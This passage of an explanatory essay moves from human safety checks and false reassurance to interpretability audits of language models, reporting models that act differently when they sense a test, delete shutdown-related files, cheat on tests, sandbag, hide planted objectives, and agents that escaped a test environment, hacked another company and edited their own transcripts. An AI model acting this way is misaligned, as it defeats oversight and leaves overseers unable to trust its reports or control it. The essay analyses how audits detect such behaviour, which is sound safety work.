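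A simulation trial from the same group, published in March 2026, gave 82 nurses medication sets with deliberate errors. Nurses working alone found 66 percent of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 78 percent. Pairs would have found 89 percent if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. Among experienced nurses, the extra check raised the share of errors found from 63 percent to 83 percent. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

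Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues from this research that hospitals should stop requiring double checks, and blames the checks' poor results on loafing. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. Loafing on that scale explains only part of the shortfall, because two independent checkers who each found 60 percent of the errors would together find 84 percent. Some errors, like some cracks, are probably hard for everyone to spot. Westbrook also leads a campaign against mandatory double checks, and the article omits the trial's overall result, which favoured independent checking.

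Other studies of double checks have mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses in a simulation, though the pairs still missed many. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Outside healthcare, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of the nine.

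A second check that adds nothing wastes time, but it does harm only if somebody counts on it. Watson and Sides report that high-hazard industries count on human checks when they claim that a whole system is reliable, despite a lack of evidence that the checks work.

### Medical screening

Doctors worry that a clean screening result will encourage people to ignore symptoms or keep up bad habits. In 2000, Mark Petticrew and colleagues reviewed the research on false negatives in British screening programmes. They thought that false negatives might delay the diagnosis of breast and cervical cancer, but found little evidence about their psychological effects.

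Carlijn van der Aalst and colleagues (2010) used a lung cancer screening trial in the Netherlands and Belgium to test whether screening affects smoking habits. They compared male smokers randomly assigned to scans or to no scans. Among those who answered a questionnaire two years later, 14.5 percent of the screening group had quit smoking, compared with 19.1 percent of the other group. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had not answered. Both groups quit more often than smokers in general, probably because people who volunteer for such a trial already worry about their lungs.

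Flu vaccination raises the same worry as partial inspection. Sandman (2018), in *False Sense of Security*, describes a 2017 survey of healthcare workers who had fallen ill with flu-like symptoms. Of those vaccinated against flu, 45 percent went to work while ill, compared with 29 percent of the unvaccinated. Perhaps the vaccinated workers assumed they only had a cold. Or perhaps people who get vaccinated, or whose employers insist on it, also find it harder to stay at home.

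### Is "false sense of security" just rhetoric?

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues that every precaution people know about also signals that they are now safer. It may reassure them more or less than it protects them. A precaution that reassures more than it protects does the most harm when the danger is serious and all the available precautions are weak, because people then need several and may stop after one.

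Sandman is just as critical of the people who make this accusation. He collected examples for decades and noticed that experts rarely accuse a precaution of creating a false sense of security unless they already dislike it. Flu experts commonly say it about masks, but hospitals that make unvaccinated staff wear masks stop saying it. In 2014 California repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves made the workers careless.

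Taking one precaution can also have the opposite effect, convincing people that they take the risk seriously so that they take other precautions too. Sandman says many studies have found that people who get a flu vaccine every year also take more of the other recommended precautions against flu. In 2013 he thought this effect made false reassurance from flu vaccines unlikely. By 2018 he had decided that both effects were real, partly because of the survey of healthcare workers.

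Sandman advises being candid about how weak a precaution is. In informal focus groups at a Malaysian hotel, some staff were told that hand-washing was "not all that great" against bird flu but was the best thing available. They planned to wash their hands more than staff who heard it praised. Sandman admits that this is not proof. If he is right, an inspector could state the coverage and probability of detection on the first page of a report without putting people off inspections.

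### Individuals and organisations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals or pairs: drivers, cyclists, mask wearers, nurses, students and smokers. Peltzman and his critics used death totals, but they were trying to explain how individual drivers behaved. There is much less evidence about organisations, which matter most in aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

Westbrook describes one exception, a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks of high-risk drugs. Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay, although a small rise in deaths could have gone unnoticed in a single unit.

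Sandman also cites a 2012 report in which Michael Osterholm and colleagues argued that health officials had oversold the seasonal flu vaccine and so reduced companies' interest in developing a better one. That would be displacement across an industry, but they inferred the effect from incentives and did not measure it, and Sandman was on the report's advisory group.

The accident record contains clearer cases, such as the older titanium fan disks that stayed in service because people trusted inspectors to find any crack. A nurse who trusts a colleague's check will usually still look at the label, but an organisation that trusts an inspection can cancel another safeguard for every product at once. If that safeguard was stopping more faults than the inspection finds, more faults get through than if there had been no inspection.

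## What interpretability audits examine and what is claimed from them

Before releasing its language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic had researchers spend several person-weeks examining the model's internal computations. They found no sign of a dangerous hidden goal, though Anthropic acknowledged that the inspection was partial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites this work among its reasons for rating the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model as very low.

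Internal examination may still be needed when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many do. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's written reasoning is complete and accurate. In one test, researchers told Claude models to carry out a secret side task while another model monitored them for it. The side task appeared in Opus 4.5's written reasoning 74 percent of the time, and in that of its successor, Opus 4.6, only 26 percent of the time.

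### Inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does further calculation and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way *activations*. These differ for every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

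Anyone with full access to a model can record all its activations exactly, but working out what they mean is difficult. A concept such as "Russia" usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and each number is part of many patterns. The volume of data adds to the difficulty. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per token at each layer would produce 640 million activations for a transcript of 1,000 tokens.

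Even fully understanding those 640 million numbers would cover only one transcript. If a model pursues a bad goal only in certain situations, and the auditors never test it in those situations, the activations they examine may show no trace of the goal.

### The tools

The simplest tool is a *probe*. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The probe then scores new activations for that one property. It takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, but it leaves everything else in the model unexplained. It may also measure something that merely correlated with the property in the labelled examples, rather than the property itself.

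A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labelled examples, breaks the activations from one layer into a few active patterns, called *features*, from a dictionary that may contain millions. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. Adding the active features back together approximates the original activations, so researchers can measure how much is missing. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35 percent of the variation in one middle layer unexplained. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with such approximations in 2024, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

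An *attribution graph* traces how, in a single transcript, features in a model's early layers lead to features in later ones, and finally to one chosen output token. To draw it, researchers replace parts of the model with a simpler substitute built from features. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. Graphs are therefore better for following up a suspicion than for searching a whole model.

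An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic made one from an early version of Opus 4.6, and it writes a few paragraphs about each token. Given the activations at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme that was probably about a rabbit. It also suggested that the text came from an informal web page of about 2015 to 2020, but the line was a researchers' test prompt. The oracle may have made this up, or it may have accurately described a wrong guess inside the model. The method doesn't check descriptions against the activations, so the share of the activations that a description leaves out is unknown.

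In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model describes activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals provides a check on how much the description left out. But a close match does not prove that the description is true. The two models are trained together and could come to use ordinary phrases as a private code, or the description could contain false details that do not affect the rebuilding.

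### What Anthropic found in Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with the model, describes how its researchers used several of these tools. They monitored only selected features, related to subjects such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training. Another Claude model then searched the flagged transcripts for ones that deserved attention.

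In one test, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had lied deliberately. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while processing the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's. But deception features also became active just after the answer, and the oracle's description of that point referred to a "deceptive response". Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but had then registered its own answer as misleading. The company had "no evidence" that the behaviour would spread to other kinds of deception, though it called this a theoretical concern.

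Another graph helped to explain why the model answered 48 to a geometry problem after repeatedly calculating the correct answer of 24. Training had wrongly rewarded 48. The graph traced the answer to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model was processing the question, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

In both cases, researchers started from odd behaviour and used the internal evidence to explain it. Such explanations can also make bad behaviour look harmless. In behavioural tests, Opus 4.6 was more likely to delete files about shutting down AI systems than other files. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 write an overall assessment of Opus 4.6, which cited interpretability evidence that the model may have treated those files as fake. That would mean self-preservation was not the motive. Anthropic found the assessment "largely fair". The explanation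 may well be right, but Pratt & Whitney's inspectors also had an innocent explanation for each warm spot on a fan blade. Researchers could test the explanation for Opus 4.6 by making the files more realistic and checking whether the model still deletes them.

A purely behavioural test would have missed other findings. An earlier study used a fictional company, Jones Foods, whose partnership with Anthropic required an AI model to play down animal welfare. When an early version of Opus 4.6 received prompts in the same format, it sometimes referred to Jones Foods' instructions, although the prompts did not mention the company. The final version no longer did this when Anthropic repeated the experiment, but the oracle's descriptions of the model's activations still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the study was published.

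Anthropic's researchers also compared the model at different stages of training and examined by hand the features whose activity had changed most. They did not see "any particularly concerning patterns". This result is somewhat reassuring, because the same comparison had revealed a large rise in test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it covers only the largest changes, and only those in features the researchers could interpret.

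### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that can recognise tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend.

Researchers looked for unstated awareness of being tested in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. They ran the oracle on 50 random tokens from each response and had another Claude model judge whether the descriptions mentioned being tested. One mention was enough to count as awareness. Anthropic reports "very high rates" by this measure, including in many responses whose text didn't mention a test.

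This way of counting can overstate awareness. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 percent of tokens, and its errors were independent, 64 percent of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64). Such errors probably do not explain the whole result, because the rate fell substantially when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested.

To suppress it, the researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts. One prompt might describe an AI being tested, and the other an AI having a conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a pattern associated with being tested, and the researchers subtracted a little of that pattern while the model was running. They tried four such patterns, and random ones for comparison.

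One of the four moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, in which an AI system puts the model through simulated situations. Opus 4.6 became more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions. It misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may help with misuse more in real life than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users.

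In the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever pattern the researchers suppressed. This is encouraging, but rates of unspoken awareness in the blackmail test "remained fairly high" even after suppression reduced them. The experiment therefore does not show what the model would do if it had no suspicion at all.

### How much weight the internal evidence carried

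Anthropic bases its case that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, consistently pursued goals on three claims: that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have such goals, that its assessment found none, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment. Anthropic considers none of these sufficient alone. Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for the second claim, alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. It is also one of seven considerations for the third.

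In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic calls it "likely, though not certain" that the internal investigation would have caught a bad goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think the investigation was likely to catch one that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied. More generally, Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough for a "definitive assessment", and compares its position to that of neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

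The updating formula shows how different those two statements are. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of goal has a 5 percent prior probability. If "likely" means that the investigation had a 75 percent chance of finding a broadly active goal, a clean result lowers the probability of such a goal to 1.3 percent. If the investigation had a 10 percent chance of finding a goal that depends on context, a clean result lowers that probability only to 4.5 percent. Nobody has measured either detection rate for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic has tried its audit methods on weaker models with planted behaviours.

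Anthropic takes this difference into account in its overall conclusion. It assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, context-dependent faults that nobody has found, and relies on monitoring and security controls to contain them. At least in writing, Anthropic did not use the clean result to replace other safeguards. With those safeguards included, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

However, counting sources of evidence may understate how much the assessment depended on interpretability. Most of the assessment consisted of behavioural tests, which are informative only if the model's awareness of being tested did not distort the results. Anthropic thought it had not because of better tests, data from real use and its interpretability tools. If the tools gave misleading results about this, some of the behavioural evidence would be weaker too.

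### Later models

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers estimated which ones had influenced the model's output. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that they again looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so, and suppressed this awareness to see whether its behaviour changed.

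The main claims about the next models were based on their behaviour. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards than Mythos. On the launch page, Anthropic said that its automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low".

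Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the rating in September, putting the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change therefore came from the models' conduct, and the summary of the card does not cite any finding about the models' internals as a reason. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

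By then Anthropic was routinely scoring models' unspoken awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model had made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the behavioural results.

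A simple outside experiment suggests that test awareness can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task, but it does show that researchers can measure the effect of test awareness without access to a model's internals.

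### Other developers

OpenAI has studied the same problem by looking at models' behaviour rather than their internals. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

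In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched ways to edit those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the ones it checked. METR also could not query the main model involved. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) argues that investigators needed to see inside the model and apparently never did. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of interpretability or activations in either.

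The tools might not have helped much. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks in complicated environments. The team had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after simple probes proved better at detecting harmful requests. In January 2026 Google DeepMind researchers described how such probes were being used to detect misuse of its Gemini models. These probes continuously monitor for one known problem, which is a much narrower job than auditing a model for unknown ones.

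### Brain scans and false assurance

The most ambitious hope comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) describes something like a brain scan for AI models. It would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers could scan a model, fix the problems they found and scan it again. The essay says Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems this way by 2027. Ten months later, the *Risk Report* claimed much less, since Anthropic did not expect its investigation to catch bad goals outside the contexts it had studied.

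Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda thinks interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to find misalignment is little evidence of its absence, because the tools miss too much and nobody can be sure of having looked everywhere. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable either, and recommends using both as imperfect layers of defence.

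Nanda and Anthropic are closer than the two essays suggest. They agree about goals that appear only in unusual contexts. They differ over broadly active goals, where Anthropic thinks its methods would probably succeed, and measuring the probability of detection would settle this. Nanda may also trust positive findings a little too much. Deception features were active when Opus 4.6 reported 491, and an auditor who stopped there might have claimed that the model was lying on purpose.

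Other critics worry about how people will use the results. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie warned in 2023 that interpretability could create a false sense of control. Stephen Casper wrote in 2024 of a growing concern that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained by "safety washing" (research that makes a company look safer than it is) than by practical safety benefits.

In the *Risk Report* and the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic claims to have explained particular episodes, seen no alarming pattern among the features it inspected, and had a good chance of noticing one kind of bad goal. It does not claim in either document that researchers have looked inside a model and found it safe, which is the claim these critics fear. Its broader safety claims rest mainly on behavioural tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than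 its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

Readers could still come to believe the feared claim even if nobody makes it. The *Risk Report* states on page 29 that the internal investigation would probably miss context-dependent faults. The summary table near the front omits this and lists "alignment audits to assess the possibility of dangerous goals" among the measures that reduce the risk of sabotage. An audit reduces risk only if somebody would act on a bad result, and a clean result does not make the model any safer. Someone who reads only the table could easily count the audit as a safeguard.

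## Missed faults and false findings in interpretability audits

Nobody knows how likely Anthropic's investigation was to catch a bad goal in Opus 4.6. But researchers can measure detection rates on models with planted behaviours, much as the nuclear industry tests inspectors on steel with known cracks.

### One hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early blind trial of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training, and its grades can have systematic errors. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on these documents. They then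 trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

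The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but also prompting and searches of the training data, so the result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a fairly low detection rate. If each team had only a 37 percent chance of success, all three would still succeed 5 percent of the time (0.37³ = 0.05). The trial also could not show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm, because it had one model and no harmless ones for comparison.

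### Fifty-six models

*AuditBench* allows much broader tests. It plants 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions of the model, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess.

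The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under test, and the developers usually gave it one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. The developers ran every audit 16 times.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
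| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and the continuation may contain traces of its training. The helper model writes many varied prompts for the auditor. Without a helper, the same three tools did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which translates activations from a middle layer directly into words, gave little benefit on average.

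The auditor's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Half of the models had learned it from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 percent on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

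On the easiest type of model, tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Someone who tested the tools only on the easiest models would have concluded that they help. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

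### Behaviours outside the search

One of the planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped the auditor find it. Several of them used 50 general prompts, which probably didn't trigger the behaviour. A helper model had the model under test generate users' messages, and some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

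A different method has the same limitation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), the auditor trains a model a little further on examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only 5 percent of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it unusually easily. The method exposed the hidden behaviour in four of five models, but only when the examples matched that behaviour. An auditor who tested for flattery would not have found that a model avoids being shut down. The method missed the fifth model's habit of completing only some of the items in a task, even when the examples matched it.

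Experiments have shown that AI audits miss planted behaviours that they don't test for. There is a strong argument that audits of released models have missed natural behaviours in the same way, but experiments haven't shown this.

### Evidence that the auditor failed to use

Like the inspectors who dismissed warm spots on fan blades, AI auditors sometimes fail to use evidence they already have. AuditBench calls this the "tool-to-agent gap".

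One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for cheating on tests.

Some auditors hardly used their tools. Those given text completion without a helper never tried it in two thirds of the runs. Others relied on a tool too much. Auditors with Petri's transcripts tested the model directly about a third as often as those with chat alone, and they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the transcripts. But the transcripts did help auditors find another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17.

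Good clues from inside the model sometimes helped the auditor a lot. When auditing one model that opposed AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that use a helper model and don't examine the audited model's internals.

Human auditors have missed faults too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. The auditors could not reliably tell them apart. The trial had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate, but it showed that harmless models can look suspicious.

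### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An auditor can also find something that isn't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis turned up spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The error came from testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 positive results.

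*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes and can expose them by running their methods on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones by reading the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then made 100 versions of BERT with random weights and trained probes on each. The probes on the real BERT were not significantly better than those on the random versions at any layer. Each word still produces its own pattern of activations in a random network, so a probe can learn to spot words like "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

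Some findings pass this check. Probes that estimated the latitude and longitude of places were clearly more accurate with activations from another model's final layers than with those from the random versions. The numbers that represented the place names already contained much of this information, but the model added to it.

The check takes little compute because as few as 20 random versions of the model are enough. If a finding had no basis in training, the real model would outscore all 20 only about one time in 21 (4.8 percent). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is, what it covers, and which rival explanations they have not ruled out.

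The harder problem is that an audit can support rival explanations of the same behaviour. A model might pass a signal along two routes and act if it arrives by either. If an auditor disables one route, the model still acts, so the other route alone seems to explain its behaviour. The auditor's explanation therefore depends on which route they disable. They can discover that both routes work by switching on each one separately when there is no signal, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which routes to try.

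*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods used had made the explanations impossible to compare.

### Scores that stand in for understanding

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how closely the features reconstruct the original activations and how well a short written description of a feature predicts where that feature is active.

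In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained models and to versions with random weights. In many cases, especially with larger models, the two sets of features got similar description scores. The scores did not reflect a difference in what the features responded to. Features from random networks tended to respond to one particular word, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

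*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. The autoencoders reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If real models are similar, an auditor's autoencoder could reproduce activations well and still have no feature for a rarely active goal.

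These experiments show that the stand-in measures can fail, but they tested tools rather than complete audits. A misleading score might lead an audit to clear a dangerous model, though no one has yet demonstrated this.

### Predicting what a change will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues devised a more direct test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help somebody predict how that behaviour will change when the prompt changes.

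The researchers used behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce, giving 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

The researchers collected many such edits, some that changed a behaviour and some that did not. An AI agent then read each conversation and predicted whether the edit would matter. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested, whether the agent came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

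The tools influenced the agents, but the misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The cause and the behaviour usually both appeared in a tool's output, but with no connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published successes of the natural language autoencoder. Two of them closely match the episodes in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer and kept giving a memorised wrong answer. In all four cases, a Claude Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Internal evidence may still help confirm a guess, but these cases do not show that the tool can suggest causes nobody would have thought of.

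An important limitation of the test is that anyone who can edit the prompt can answer its questions without an interpretability tool, by changing the prompt and seeing what happens. Auditors want such tools for questions with no easy experiment, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The tools might do better on those questions, but their failure on questions with known answers is a reason to doubt it.

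### From a success rate to a belief

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that auditors find 47 percent of them, as they did in the easiest AuditBench models with tools that read or alter activations. The auditors then find 47 and miss 53. If they never raise a false alarm, they report the other 953 models as clean, so a model reported as clean still has a 5.6 percent chance of a hidden behaviour (53/953). With chat alone they would find 40 percent, and that chance would be 6.2 percent. On these figures, the activation tools lower the remaining risk by less than one percentage point compared with chat alone.

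AuditBench cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the auditor always makes ten guesses. If auditors wrongly flagged 20 percent of the 900 harmless models and nobody cleared them afterwards, only 720 would get a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden behaviour would then rise to 6.9 percent (53/773). The table adds the hardest type of model, using the average success rate over all tools.

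| Type of model | Behaviours found | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result, no false alarms | The same, with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 47% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Hardest | 22% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

In the worst case, auditors flag harmless models almost as often as harmful ones, and a clean result lowers the estimated probability that a model is harmful only from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

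The success rates are probably too generous for this purpose. An auditor who submits ten guesses about every model never reports a clean result, and one limited to a single guess would be right less often. The averages also hide large differences between behaviours, as the averages in the reactor trials did between cracks. With chat alone, the auditor nearly always found the concern for animal welfare but found the opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A clean result would therefore be good evidence against the first behaviour but almost none against the second.

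### Planted and natural behaviours

The success rates in the table apply to a released model only if natural behaviours are about as hard to find as planted ones. There are reasons to think natural behaviours could be either easier or harder to find.

Planting a behaviour in a model usually involves intensive training on a narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models trained this way with the originals, using activations on the first few words of ordinary web text unrelated to the training. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". An AI auditor given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models,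 and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

Natural behaviours may not leave the traces that planted ones do. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about the code, is usually already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

Tests that plant behaviours more realistically support this concern. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, including a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods and kept each habit about equally strong. Habits mixed into a stage of the model's ordinary training were usually among the hardest to read from the activations. Activation oracles identified the habit 41 percent of the time in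 the original models and 16 percent of the time in models trained on the original models' answers.

The tools also worked best when the researchers could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the habit. Anthropic can compare versions from different stages of its own training, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model.

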